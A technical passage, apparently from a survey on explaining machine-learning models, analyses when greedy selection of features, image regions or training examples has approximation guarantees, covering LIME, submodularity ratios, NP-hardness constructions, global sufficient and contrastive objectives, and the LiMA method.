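The guarantee compares R² values on the masked images that LIME generated, but it doesn't limit how badly the regression describes the network. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Across random masks, neither patch is correlated with the output, and using both doesn't help a linear regression. With enough samples, λ_min is close to 1, yet the best R² is close to 0 and any five patches give about the same R².

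The guarantee also doesn't depend on the fill, the content that replaces hidden patches. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* tests a variant of LIME that fills them with realistic content from an image generator instead of grey. The rest of LIME stays the same, including how it draws the masks, so λ_min and the eigenvalue guarantee don't change. But the network receives different images and may produce different outputs, which can change the explanation.

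For tables, the guarantee conflicts with realism. Sampling income and debt independently makes the columns nearly uncorrelated and λ_min high, but it also produces applicants with combinations of income and debt that the bank never sees, and the surrogate has to fit the model's outputs for them. Sampling realistic applicants restores the 0.8 correlation between the columns and lowers the guarantee to 18%.

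Small samples also inflate the R² score. If the network's outputs had nothing to do with the patches, the best five of the 30 patches would reach an R² of about 0.35 by chance on 50 masked images, and about 0.02 on 1,000. A user can detect this by generating new masks and checking how well the fitted regression predicts the network's outputs on them. The eigenvalue guarantee can't be used to detect it, because the guarantee applies to the R² on the original sample, which includes chance patterns.

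### Selecting training examples instead of features

The same mathematics applies to explanations made of training examples. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) looks for a small set of training examples that best accounts for a chosen group of predictions. It represents each example by a gradient, which records how the model's log-likelihood for that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. The *Fisher kernel* measures the similarity of two examples by multiplying their gradients together after rescaling them. Two images can therefore count as similar because the model treats them alike, even if their pixels differ.

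Let K_S be the table of similarities among the training examples in S, and let z_S list their average similarities to the examples whose predictions need explaining. The objective is

g(S) = z_Sᵀ K_S⁻¹ z_S.

This has the same form as R², with K in place of the correlations among features and z in place of their correlations with the target. A set scores well if a weighted combination of its examples' gradients is close to the average gradient of the examples to be explained. Greedily selecting k examples achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−mk/(Mr)) of the score of the best r examples, where m and M are now the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the relevant blocks of K.

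Khanna and colleagues don't report m or M for their datasets, so the size of the guarantee is unknown. It may well be small, because large training sets often contain near-duplicates with almost the same gradients, and these push m towards zero just as duplicate columns do in a regression.

Their experiments test whether the selected examples affect the model. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and selected the 300 training images most responsible for its errors on 4s and 9s. Removing the top 50, 100 or 200 images and retraining improved accuracy on the test data, while removing random images generally reduced it. Removing all 300 lowered accuracy again, probably because the list by then included useful images. In another test, they took most of the emails in a spam dataset, flipped 20% of their labels, and used the method to choose which emails to recheck.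 The method found more of the flipped labels than an existing one based on influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affects a prediction.

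## Why objectives that query the model directly usually have no guarantee

The greedy guarantee requires four conditions: the objective is monotone, its submodularity ratio γ is positive, greedy selection evaluates it exactly, and the empty set scores zero. R² automatically meets all of these except positive γ, and for R² the correlations among the features give a lower bound on γ. An objective that queries the model directly can violate all four. Only the empty-set condition is easy to fix, by subtracting the empty set's score.

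Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the local sufficient objective with independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Among the inputs that agree with x on S, f(S) is then the fraction that get the same label as x.

### Features that lower the score

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have no past default or have a guarantor. In symbols, it outputs 1 for "not x₁, or x₂". It approves an applicant with both a default and a guarantor, the input (1, 1). With nothing fixed, three of the four inputs lead to approval, so the empty set scores 3/4. With the default fixed, approval depends only on the guarantor, so the score drops to 1/2. Also fixing the guarantor raises it to 1.

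Objectives that query the model directly usually have no guarantee because most real inputs contain some evidence against the label the model gave. Adding features that carry this evidence can lower the objective, as it did in Carter and colleagues' pixel experiments.

The local contrastive objective is not monotone either. If only the guarantor varies, the label changes with probability 1/2, but if the default varies too, the probability falls to 1/4. Bassan and colleagues use this example with x₁ flipped to show that neither local objective is monotone. For the contrastive objective, their appendix gives the probability that the label stays the same, so the probability that it changes is 1 minus each value.

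In the proof, monotonicity ensures that the greedy set and the best set O together score at least as high as O alone. With coin-flip features, each extra feature can at most double the shortfall 1 − f(S), which happens when all the inputs with the wrong label lie in the half that agrees with x on the new feature. If O scores 1, the shortfall stays at zero and this step still holds. But if O scores 0.95, four greedy picks outside O can lower the combined score to 0.2.

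A method that changes one feature at a time can also get stuck. Suppose a model outputs 0 if exactly two of its three features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the scores are as follows.

| Features fixed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Any one | 0.5 |
| Any two | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 |

Forward selection that stops when every remaining feature lowers the score returns the empty set and misses the perfect score. Backward elimination with a target of 0.6 stops at all three features, even though the empty set meets the target, because removing any one feature lowers the score to 0.5.

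The set that backward elimination returns here isn't even subset-minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that backward elimination always returns a subset-minimal set for monotone objectives but can fail to for local ones. This failure can't happen when the target is 1 and the draws cover every setting of the free features, because a set that forces the label still forces it after the user adds more features. For lower targets, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

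### Features that help mainly together

A monotone query objective can still have a very small γ. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if k particular features are all 1, and consider an input where they are. Fixing one of these features doubles the probability of the label, so the score rises from 1/2ᵏ with none fixed to 1 with all of them fixed. The first feature adds only 1/2ᵏ, while all k together add 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Dividing the sum of the individual gains by the joint gain gives

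γ = k / (2ᵏ − 1).

No other choice of sets gives a smaller fraction, because the fraction for a group of s of these features is s/(2ˢ − 1), whatever is already fixed, and this falls as s grows.

| Features in the conjunction | γ | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

Greedy selection still finds the whole conjunction if every other feature has zero gain, because each of the k features has a small positive gain. The low ratio is harmful only if the model also contains decoys, which are features with slightly larger gains that lead to a worse set.

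For example, take a model with 30 features that outputs 1 in two cases: if features 1 to 5 are all 1, or if at least 16 of the other 25 are. The input to explain is all ones, and k = 5. The empty set scores 0.14. In the first round, adding any one of features 1 to 5 raises the score by 2.8 percentage points, while adding any one of the other 25 raises it by 3.8. Greedy selection therefore picks one of the 25, even though features 1 to 5 together guarantee an output of 1.

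In later rounds the decoys' gains grow, because fewer of the remaining decoys have to be 1 for the total to reach 16. The gains of features 1 to 5 shrink slightly. Greedy selection therefore picks five decoys and scores 0.43, while features 1 to 5 score 1. Its gain over the empty set is 34% of the best gain. Because of the conjunction, γ is at most 0.16, so the theorem's guarantee is at most 15%.

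Greedy search misses longer conjunctions more easily. If the conjunction had ten features instead of five, each would add less than a tenth of a percentage point in the first round, and the search would pick even very weak decoys first.

The submodularity ratio can be zero when the label is a parity function, which depends only on whether the number of 1s among k relevant features is odd or even. Take k to be at least 2. If any of these features is left free, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a set scores 1/2 unless it contains all k. Adding any one feature to the empty set gains nothing and adding all k gains 1/2, so the ratio is zero.

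With two relevant features among 30, the first round of greedy selection produces 30 identical scores. If the software breaks ties at random, it has a 1/15 chance of picking one of the relevant features first, and the second round then finds the other. Otherwise, two picks can't include both. Exhaustive search finds the pair in at most 435 evaluations.

### Guarantees without submodularity

An objective does not need to be submodular for the guarantee to apply. Bassan and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" is true, and calculate all eight scores for the input (1, 1, 1).

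| Features fixed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| 1, or 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/8 on its own, nothing when added after feature 2, and 1/4 when added after feature 3. Bassan and colleagues use this example to show that the objective is neither submodular nor supermodular, since a feature's gain can both shrink and grow as other features are included.

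But the scores in the table never fall as features are added, and they give a high γ. The smallest fraction occurs when features 1 and 3 join the empty set. Their individual gains are 1/8 and 3/8 and their joint gain is 5/8, so the fraction is 0.8. Features 2 and 3 give the same value, and every other choice gives at least 1. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed at least 55% of the best gain over the empty set. With k = 2, it picks feature 3 and then feature 1, which achieves the best gain.

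So the theorem can apply to a query objective, but a user with a black-box model has no known positive lower bound on γ before the search. The correlations in a regression provide one, but scores from a black box don't, because the score of an untested set can be almost anything. Elenberg and colleagues note that a single additional feature can change γ drastically.

### Different ratios for different inputs

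Measuring γ on a few inputs doesn't help much either, because γ can vary widely across inputs to the same model. Suppose a model approves only applicants who have both a steady job and savings.

| Job, savings | Label | Behaviour of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Approved | γ = 0.67, because each feature doubles the chance of approval |
| 0, 0 | Rejected | γ = 1, because either feature alone settles the matter |
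| 0, 1 | Rejected | Not monotone, because fixing the savings lowers the score from 3/4 to 1/2 |

The ratio can even be 1 on one input and 0 on another. Suppose the model also approves anyone with a guarantor, and the software fills missing features with zeros instead of random values. Each score is then the model's output, 0 or 1. For an applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor, the score is 0 until S contains both the job and the savings. Neither raises the score alone, so γ = 0. For an applicant who has only a guarantor, that feature raises the score from 0 to 1 and the others never change it, so γ = 1.

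Both approvals come from the same rules and the same fill, but one applicant qualifies through a combination of facts and the other through a single fact. In a large network, a user usually can't tell in advance which kind of input they have.

### What queries alone can find

When γ is zero, a method other than greedy selection might still do well. But there are monotone objectives on which no method can, if all it can do is evaluate sets. Choose one set T of k features at random, keep it secret, and define

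f(S) = 1 if S has more than k features or S = T, and f(S) = 0 otherwise.

This objective is monotone, because adding a feature to T gives a set with more than k features. Among sets of size k, T scores 1 and all others score 0.

A set with fewer than k features always scores 0, and one with more than k always scores 1, so evaluating either gives no information about T. Evaluating another set of size k rules out only that set. For five features out of 30, a method that evaluates 1,000 sets and then guesses has a 0.7% chance of returning T. To have an even chance, it must evaluate about half of the 142,506 candidates. No method is reliably better than exhaustive search, so none can guarantee any positive share of the best score.

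A real model can produce this objective. If the input is all ones and removed features are set to zero, a network produces it by outputting 1 when more than k of its inputs are 1, or when the k features in T are the only inputs equal to 1.

Knowing that the objective is supermodular, meaning that an item's gain never shrinks as the set grows, doesn't help. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), which studies how to choose among sources of information, gives a supermodular objective where sets of up to k items score 0, except for one secret set of size k that scores 0.5, and larger sets score their size minus k. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a non-zero share of the best score without exponentially many queries.

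Limiting how much a feature's gain can grow as other features are added would restore some guarantee. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) studies objectives that are the sum of a monotone submodular part and a monotone supermodular part. For each feature, it divides the supermodular part's gain when the feature is added first by its gain when the feature is added last. If the smallest of these ratios is 1/16, so that a gain can grow up to 16-fold, no method with polynomially many queries can guarantee more than about 6% of the best score on every such objective.

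*Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (2014) uses a different measure, the largest number of other features that can raise any one feature's gain. This number is 0 for a submodular objective, 4 for a conjunction of five features, and n − 1 for the objective with the secret set. The paper's guarantees weaken as the number grows. A user would again need to know the number in advance and can't read it off a black box.

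A hidden conjunction resembles the secret set but is easy to find. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever the five inputs in T are all 1, whatever the other 25 are. With the same all-ones input and zero fill, f(S) = 1 if S contains T, and 0 otherwise. Every set that forward selection tries before its last round scores 0. If it breaks ties at random, it finds T with probability about 1 in 5,500.

Backward elimination finds T every time. A simple version goes through the features once, using 30 evaluations, and drops each one whose removal leaves the score at 1. The score falls to 0 only when a feature in T is removed. The method works because the scores of large sets depend on T here, whereas under the secret-set objective they are all the same.

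Backward elimination also has bad cases. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 to 30 are all 1. If the single pass starts with feature 1, it drops that feature because the other 29 are still enough. It then has to keep all 29, although feature 1 alone would have been enough.

### When the user can inspect the model

The secret-set argument assumes that the user can only run the model. Someone who can read its parameters might find T that way. Bassan and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, this access doesn't make the problem tractable in the worst case. Their results cover neural networks and tree ensembles, such as random forests, and apply even when the fill is a single baseline, so that evaluating a set takes only one run of the model.

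The proofs start from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of zeros and ones makes a logical formula true. The argument for sufficient sets follows.

1. Test the formula with every variable set to 1. If it is true, the problem is solved.
2. Otherwise, build a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all inputs are 1. This can be done quickly for any formula.
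3. Explain the network's output for the all-ones input, with zeros as the fill and a target score of 1. A set S meets the target exactly when the network outputs 1 with the features in S at 1 and the rest at 0.
4. The set of all features meets the target. A smaller set meets it only if it corresponds to an assignment that makes the formula true.

A fast method for finding a subset-minimal set would therefore solve satisfiability, because it would return all the features if the formula can't be true and a smaller set if it can.

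For contrastive sets, the network computes the formula alone and outputs 0 for the all-ones input. Changing the features in S to 0 flips the output only if the new assignment makes the formula true, so a contrastive set exists only if the formula is satisfiable. A method that guarantees a set within any fixed factor of the smallest has to return one whenever one exists, which would again solve satisfiability. So no fast method can have a bounded approximation factor.

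Bassan and colleagues state the same conclusion for the smallest sufficient set, but their printed argument has a gap. It relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a sufficient set exists, but one always does, because the set of all features is sufficient. Returning all n features also gives a set at most n times as large as the smallest sufficient one, unless the empty set is sufficient.

A small change to the construction gives a result nearly as strong. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, and add 9,900 features that matter only when all 10,000 features are 1. If the formula is satisfiable, some set of at most 100 features is sufficient; otherwise, only the full set is. A fast method that always found a sufficient set less than 100 times the size of the smallest one could tell these cases apart. Adding more features increases this factor.

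This agrees with *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), which gives explicit factors for neural networks. With a baseline fill or random draws, it is NP-hard to approximate the size of the smallest sufficient set to within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) for every positive ε. For random draws, this holds even for a factor of n^(1−ε), which is close to the factor of n achieved by returning all n features.

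Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that even for a model as simple as a decision tree, it is hard to approximate the smallest sufficient set when the set only has to preserve the label with a given probability. He also describes an earlier result that, for more general models, it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases. In the first, some set of at most n^ε features preserves the label with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it with probability ε or more. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, ten features are enough for a probability of 75% in the first case, but no set of fewer than 9,990 features reaches 25% in the second.

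These theorems concern the smallest-set problem, but the construction with 10,000 features also applies to the fixed-size problem. The best set of 100 features scores 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. A fast method that guaranteed any positive fraction of the best score would find a set that scores 1 whenever one exists, and so would solve satisfiability.

The results rule out a guarantee that covers every network, but they don't show that greedy selection does badly on a particular one. A network trained on flower photographs may contain nothing like a hard logical formula. The constructions also require k to grow with the formula, so they don't apply to a fixed k such as 5. The results do show that getting a guarantee requires either a further assumption about the model or replacing the local query objective with a different one, such as the global objectives for which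 Bassan and colleagues prove positive results.

### Errors in the scores

The remaining premise is that greedy selection evaluates the objective exactly. This holds if the fill is fixed, such as grey or zeros. If the fill is random, greedy selection can only estimate the objective and pick the feature with the highest estimate.

Suppose every estimate is within η of the exact score. The chosen feature's gain is then at most 2η below the largest gain available. Over k rounds, these losses add up to at most 2kη, so for a monotone objective greedy selection is guaranteed a gain of at least

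(1 − e^(−γ)) × (best gain) − 2kη.

For k = 5 and η = 0.02, the errors can reduce the guaranteed gain by up to 0.2, which may be most of it. Choosing five patches out of 30 requires 140 estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 10,800 draws per set are enough to keep all of them within 0.02 with 95% probability. That is 1.5 million runs of the network, which take 25 minutes at a millisecond each but more than two weeks at a second each. Using the same random draws for every candidate in a round usually reduces the number of draws needed, because part of the error cancels when the scores are compared.

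Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones. Horel and Singer's exponential lower bound on queries holds even when the exact objective is a coverage function once the relative error reaches n^(−1/3), which is 10% for 1,000 features.

Random errors also inflate the winning score. In the parity example, all 30 features have an exact score of 0.5 in the first round. With 100 draws each, the standard error is 0.05, and the highest of the 30 estimates will typically be about 0.6, an apparent gain of ten percentage points from a feature that adds nothing. Scoring the chosen set again with new draws removes this bias.

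Sampling noise can hide small gains. In a conjunction of ten features, fixing the first one raises the score from about 0.001 to 0.002. With 100 draws, the estimates for most sets will be exactly 0, whether or not they include a relevant feature. The difference reaches three standard errors only at about 28,000 draws per set. If the search instead starts from the full input, freeing one of the ten features lowers the score from 1 to 1/2, and ten draws are enough to detect this drop with a probability of 99.9%.

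## Objectives redesigned so that a guarantee holds

A user who can't get a guarantee for a query objective can keep the model and change the objective. The change with the clearest theory is to average the score over many inputs instead of computing it for one.

### Averaging over inputs

Bassan and colleagues prove that the global sufficient objective never falls when S gains a feature, whatever the model and the input distribution D. In the earlier loan model, which approves applicants who have no past default or have a guarantor, some local scores fall when a feature is added even though the global objective does not.

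| Past default, guarantor | Label | Score with nothing fixed | Score with the default column fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Approved | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | Approved | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Rejected | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | Approved | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

The score falls for the last applicant, but the gains for the other three outweigh the loss.

To see why this always happens, sort the inputs into groups that agree on S. If a fraction p of a group gets label 1, the members with label 1 score p and the others score 1 − p, so the group averages p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more yes-or-no feature splits the group in two. Let P₁ and P₀ be the shares of the group in which the feature is 1 and 0, and p₁ and p₀ the fractions with label 1 in each part. The group's average then rises by

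2 · P₁ · P₀ · (p₁ − p₀)²,

which can't be negative. For the default column this is 2 · ½ · ½ · (½ − 1)² = 1/8, the increase in the table. The contrastive score of S is one minus the sufficient score of everything outside S, so the global contrastive objective never falls either.

### Main effects and interactions

The squares in this argument measure variance. For any number of labels,

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_j Var(Pr[h = j given the features in S]),

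where v is the global sufficient score and j runs over the labels. A set scores well if knowing its features explains much of the variation in the model's labels.

If the features are independent, this variance splits into separate pieces. For each label, take the indicator that is 1 when the model gives that label and 0 otherwise. This indicator is a sum of uncorrelated components, one for every group T of features. The component of a single feature is its *main effect*. The component of a larger group is an *interaction*, the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. Let w(T) be the variance of component T, added up over the labels. Then

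- the sufficient score of S, minus that of the empty set, is the sum of w(T) over all non-empty groups T that lie entirely inside S;
- the contrastive score of S is the sum of w(T) over all groups T that share at least one feature with S.

The first formula holds because fixing the features in S keeps every component that uses only those features and averages the others to zero. The second is 1 minus the sufficient score of the features outside S.

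Bassan and colleagues prove, by comparing gains directly, that with independent features the global sufficient objective is supermodular and the global contrastive one is submodular. The same result follows from the two sums. A feature completes at least as many groups when it joins a larger set, so its sufficient gain never shrinks as the set grows. Its contrastive gain comes only from groups with no feature in the set yet, so that gain never grows. The contrastive objective is a coverage function like the one for the spam filter, with components in place of emails and w(T) as the weight of each.

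In a model that outputs 1 when two coin flips are both 1, the two main effects and the interaction each have weight 1/8.

| Features in S | Global sufficient score | Global contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 3/8 |

Monotonicity still holds when features are correlated, but the other two properties may not. Bassan and colleagues give an example in which the label equals feature 1 and feature 2 is correlated with it. Fixing feature 2 raises the sufficient score by 0.08 when nothing else is fixed and by 0 once feature 1 is fixed, so the gain shrinks.

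Correlation between features can greatly reduce the submodularity ratio γ of the contrastive objective. Suppose the label equals feature 1, features 1 and 2 are each 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of inputs (a correlation of 0.8). With feature 2 held fixed, feature 1 can hardly vary, so redrawing it changes the label with probability only 0.18. Redrawing feature 2 alone never changes the label, and redrawing both changes it with probability 0.5. Therefore γ is at most 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. If each feature determines the other, as with monthly and annual salary, neither can vary alone and γ is zero.

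### Guarantees for a fixed number of features

With independent features, the global contrastive objective is monotone and submodular and is zero for the empty set, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score for every k. This holds for any model, including a neural network. The scores still have to be exact, or the guarantee weakens by the error margin worked out earlier.

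The sufficient objective has no such general guarantee. Starting from the empty set, the individual gains of the relevant features add up to their main effects, while their joint gain also includes their interactions. If k is large enough to include all relevant features, γ can't exceed the main-effect share of the explained variance. In a conjunction of m coin flips, all 2ᵐ − 1 components have equal weight, so this share is m/(2ᵐ − 1), or 2/3 for two features. The local objective had the same ratio for this model. A parity function's only component is the interaction of all its relevant features, so its share is zero.

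The main effects' share of the variance is only an upper bound on γ. When the label is the majority vote of three features, that share is 3/4. But once one of the three is in the set, adding either of the other two explains another 1/4 of the variance, and adding both explains another 3/4, so γ is at most 2/3.

Greedy selection can do as badly as the bound for a small submodularity ratio allows. Suppose a bank's model reads 30 independent columns, each 0 or 1. Column 3 is 1 for one applicant in ten, and each of the others is 1 for half of them. When column 3 is 0, the model approves applicants whose columns 1 and 2 differ. When column 3 is 1, the model takes a majority vote of columns 4 to 30.

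The best pair under the sufficient objective is columns 1 and 2, which together raise the score from 0.5 to 0.905. Neither column helps alone, so greedy selection starts with one of the voting columns, which adds about 0.0001, and then picks column 3. It ends with a score of 0.501, an increase of 0.3% of the best possible gain.

A better search algorithm doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a code column determines which two other columns the model compares, and the model approves an applicant if those two match. The codes are equally common, and the other columns are independent coin flips. Once S contains the code, the score is 1/2 plus half the share of compared pairs that lie inside S. The best set therefore contains the code and the k other columns with the most compared pairs among them. Finding those columns is the densest k-subgraph problem, for which no known fast method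 guarantees a constant share of the optimum.

### Smallest global sets

Both global objectives are monotone even when features are correlated, so backward elimination always returns a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues point out that the search is also fast for any model when D is a fixed table of data. The user runs the model once on every row. A program then scores a set S by grouping the rows with the same values for the features in S and counting the labels in each group, so the search needs no further model runs or masked inputs. For a decision tree with independent features, a program can compute the score exactly by going through pairs of leaves.

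There may be very many subset-minimal sets. For a majority vote of 31 coin flips, all sets of the same size have the same score, so with a suitable target, all 300,540,195 sets of 15 features are subset-minimal.

Scoring on a fixed table also rewards columns that merely identify rows. If the table includes a customer number, every group contains a single row, so that column alone has a perfect sufficient score. Groups of a few rows cause a milder version of this problem. Ten yes-or-no columns can divide 10,000 rows into 1,024 groups. If those columns have nothing to do with the label and the two labels are equally common, chance imbalances within the groups still raise the score by about 0.05.

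For the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues analyse forward selection that stops at the target. With independent features and a fixed dataset D, they state that the contrastive set it returns is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most

O(ln(v(all features) / min_i v({i}))),

where v is now the contrastive score. They bound this in turn by O(ln |D|), where |D| is the number of rows, and call it a constant because the dataset is fixed. The O hides a fixed multiplier.

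Assuming both a fixed dataset and independent features is very restrictive. If n columns each take at least two values and are exactly independent in the data, every combination of values must occur. The dataset D then has at least 2ⁿ rows, which is over a billion for 30 columns. Therefore n is at most log₂ |D| ≈ 1.44 ln |D|, and returning all n features achieves the O(ln |D|) bound.

A more practical reading is to draw each column independently from the values in the table. The columns are then independent by construction, but the rows mix values from different applicants. There are also too many combinations to enumerate, so the user can no longer compute the scores exactly and has to estimate them by sampling.

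The first form of the bound also has the wrong denominator for submodular objectives in general. The bound comes from a 1982 theorem of Wolsey that uses gains from late in the search, which can be much smaller than any individual score. In the spam filter setting, suppose two words each cover a different half of the emails. A third word, a decoy, covers slightly more than half, and each further decoy covers slightly more than half of the remaining emails, along with many already covered. The decoys can be chosen so that every word covers at least a quarter of the emails, which means the printed ratio never exceeds 4. But the number of words greedy selection needs still grows with the logarithm of the number of emails, even though the first two words cover all of them.

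The paper's appendix states a matching lower bound for data without independence, using a reduction from set cover. The printed construction doesn't quite encode set cover, because a pair of rows contributes only if S contains every feature on which the two rows differ, whereas in set cover a single word is enough to cover an email.

For sufficient sets, the bound has an additional term, 1/(1 − κ), which Bassan and colleagues attribute to a 2021 paper by Shi, Yang and Wang. They define the *total curvature* as

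κ = 1 − min_i [v(all) − v(all except i)] / [v({i}) − v(∅)].

This is the usual definition for submodular objectives. For a supermodular objective, adding a feature last raises the objective at least as much as adding it first, so the fraction is at least 1 and κ is zero or negative. The additional term is then at most 1. With two labels, every sufficient score is at least 1/2, so the logarithm is at most ln 2. The printed bound would therefore keep the size of the greedy set within a fixed factor of the smallest set's size for every two-label model.

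The bank's 30-column model rules this out. Columns 1 and 2 are enough to reach a target of 0.9, but greedy selection picks column 3 and all 27 voting columns before them, so it returns all 30. Adding more voting columns can make the factor arbitrarily large. Columns 1 and 2 can be given tiny main effects so that the fraction is defined, and the order of selection stays the same.

The term would behave as intended if the fraction were inverted to the first gain divided by the last, which is how *Greed is Still Good* measures supermodular curvature. Columns 1 and 2 would then make κ almost 1 and the bound very large.

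The proof also removes every feature that scores the same on its own as the empty set, on the grounds that the model ignores it. This is correct for contrastive scores, but for sufficient scores it would remove every relevant feature of a parity function.

### Scores built to have diminishing gains

Global objectives don't directly apply to the patches of a photograph. In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a score for single images and described it as submodular. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) revised the method in a follow-up with the same main title and named it LiMA. The score is a weighted sum of four terms. These terms use a feature extractor, which is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and a target direction, such as the extractor's output for the whole image or the text "daisy".

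- *Consistency* is the similarity between the target and the extractor's output when only the regions in S are visible.
- *Collaboration* is one minus the same similarity when the regions in S are hidden and the rest are visible.
- *Confidence* is high when the model strongly favours one label. LiMA computes it from the entropy of the label probabilities, while the 2024 version needs a network trained to report its own uncertainty.
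- *Effectiveness* adds up, over the regions in S, the distance from each region to the most similar other region in S. It rewards variety.

The 2024 version gives all four terms equal weight. Effectiveness grows with the number of regions while the other terms don't, so it can dominate for larger sets. LiMA uses weights of 20, 5, 0.05 and 0.01, so consistency and collaboration determine most choices. These two terms closely resemble the local sufficient and contrastive objectives.

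Both papers state that the score is monotone and submodular, assuming that each added region "is contributing to model interpretation". They then apply the 63% guarantee. If this assumption means that each region raises the score, it amounts to monotonicity and doesn't imply the diminishing gains that submodularity requires.

Suppose an extractor recognises a flower only when two particular patches are both visible. The similarity is 0.8 with both, 0.12 with either one and 0.1 with neither. With LiMA's weights for consistency and collaboration, whichever patch is chosen first adds 0.4 + 3.4 = 3.8 to the score, and the other then adds 13.6 + 0.1 = 13.7, more than three times as much. The patches' separate gains total 7.6 and their joint gain is 17.5, so the ratio γ is at most 7.6/17.5, or 0.43, and the guarantee is at most 35%.

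The collaboration term helps in this example. With consistency alone, the first patch would add only 0.4, and the search could easily pass over it. However, the papers include the term because some regions matter little on their own but are indispensable in a group, which submodularity rules out.

Effectiveness can also fall when a region is added. Two regions at a distance of 1 from each other score 2. Adding a near-copy of the first lowers the total to about 1, because the first region and its copy are now almost no distance from their nearest neighbour.

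Measurements in the LiMA paper suggest that such violations occur in practice. Chen and colleagues revealed the regions of 2,000 images to ImageBind, a network trained on several types of data, and counted the steps at which its response fell by more than 0.5. They found more of these drops for the 1,000 images that the network misclassified than for the 1,000 it classified correctly. They also write that the way a region's effect depends on the other regions doesn't imply "global submodularity". For this score, the 63% figure is best treated as conditional on a property that the design doesn't ensure.

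### LiMA's search and results

LiMA ranks all the regions of an image instead of stopping at k. For the usual 49 regions, plain greedy selection needs 1,225 evaluations to produce the full ranking. LiMA avoids some of these by filling the ranking from both ends.

1. Score every unranked region as an addition to the front list, and add the best one to that list.
2. Take the few regions with the lowest scores as candidates for the bottom of the ranking.
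3. Score each candidate together with the regions already at the bottom, and move the one with the lowest result there.
4. Repeat until every region has a place.

With one candidate per round, this takes about 625 evaluations. Using more candidates makes the choice at the bottom more thorough but requires more evaluations. Chen and colleagues report that the search is 1.6 times faster than plain greedy selection. For a submodular score, they state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

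Without submodularity, the bottom list introduces a new kind of error. A region with a small early gain may become essential once its partner is in the set, but by then the search may have permanently ranked it near the bottom. Lazy greedy made a similar mistake with the debt column.

The main tests measure *insertion*, the model's average response as the top-ranked regions are added one by one, and *deletion*, its average response as they are removed. The next table gives results for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on 5,000 correctly classified photographs. RISE scores regions with random masks, and Grad-ECLIP uses the network's gradients.

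| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.53 | 0.16 | 500 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1, plus a gradient |
| The 2024 version | 0.68 | 0.14 | not reported |
| LiMA | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1,660 |

LiMA took 8.8 seconds per image and RISE took 2.0. The 2024 version had smaller leads in its own tests. Chen and colleagues report that its insertion scores were 0.2% to 6.1% higher than those of HSIC-Attribution, another method based on random masks, on two face datasets and one bird dataset. The 2024 version's regions also depended on another explanation method, which ranked the patches before the search began, whereas LiMA uses a standard segmentation of the image.

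These results show that the search works well on its own score. LiMA's lead is less surprising than its size suggests, because the score's consistency and collaboration terms reward almost the same things that insertion and deletion measure. Insertion tracks the model's response to the visible regions, and deletion tracks its response to what remains after those regions are removed. The competing methods don't search for either. LiMA doesn't always lead on *μFidelity*, a measure further from the score, which is the correlation between the importance of hidden regions and the drop in the model's output. For ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, LiMA reached 0.42 and HSIC-Attribution 0.58. None of these tests compares greedy selection with the best set.

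### Information about the label

A further option is to score features by the *mutual information* between them and the model's label. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y in bits, and H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains on average once the features in S are known, then

I(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

Like the global sufficient objective, this score is monotone for every distribution and zero for the empty set. Whether its gains diminish depends on which kind of independence holds. The score can also be written as H(X_S) − H(X_S | Y), the uncertainty about the features minus the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The first term, H(X_S), is a submodular function of S.

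- If the features are independent *among inputs with the same label*, the second term is a plain sum over features. I is then submodular, and greedy selection has the 63% guarantee.
- If the features are independent *overall*, the first term is a plain sum. I is then supermodular, and the guarantee is lost.

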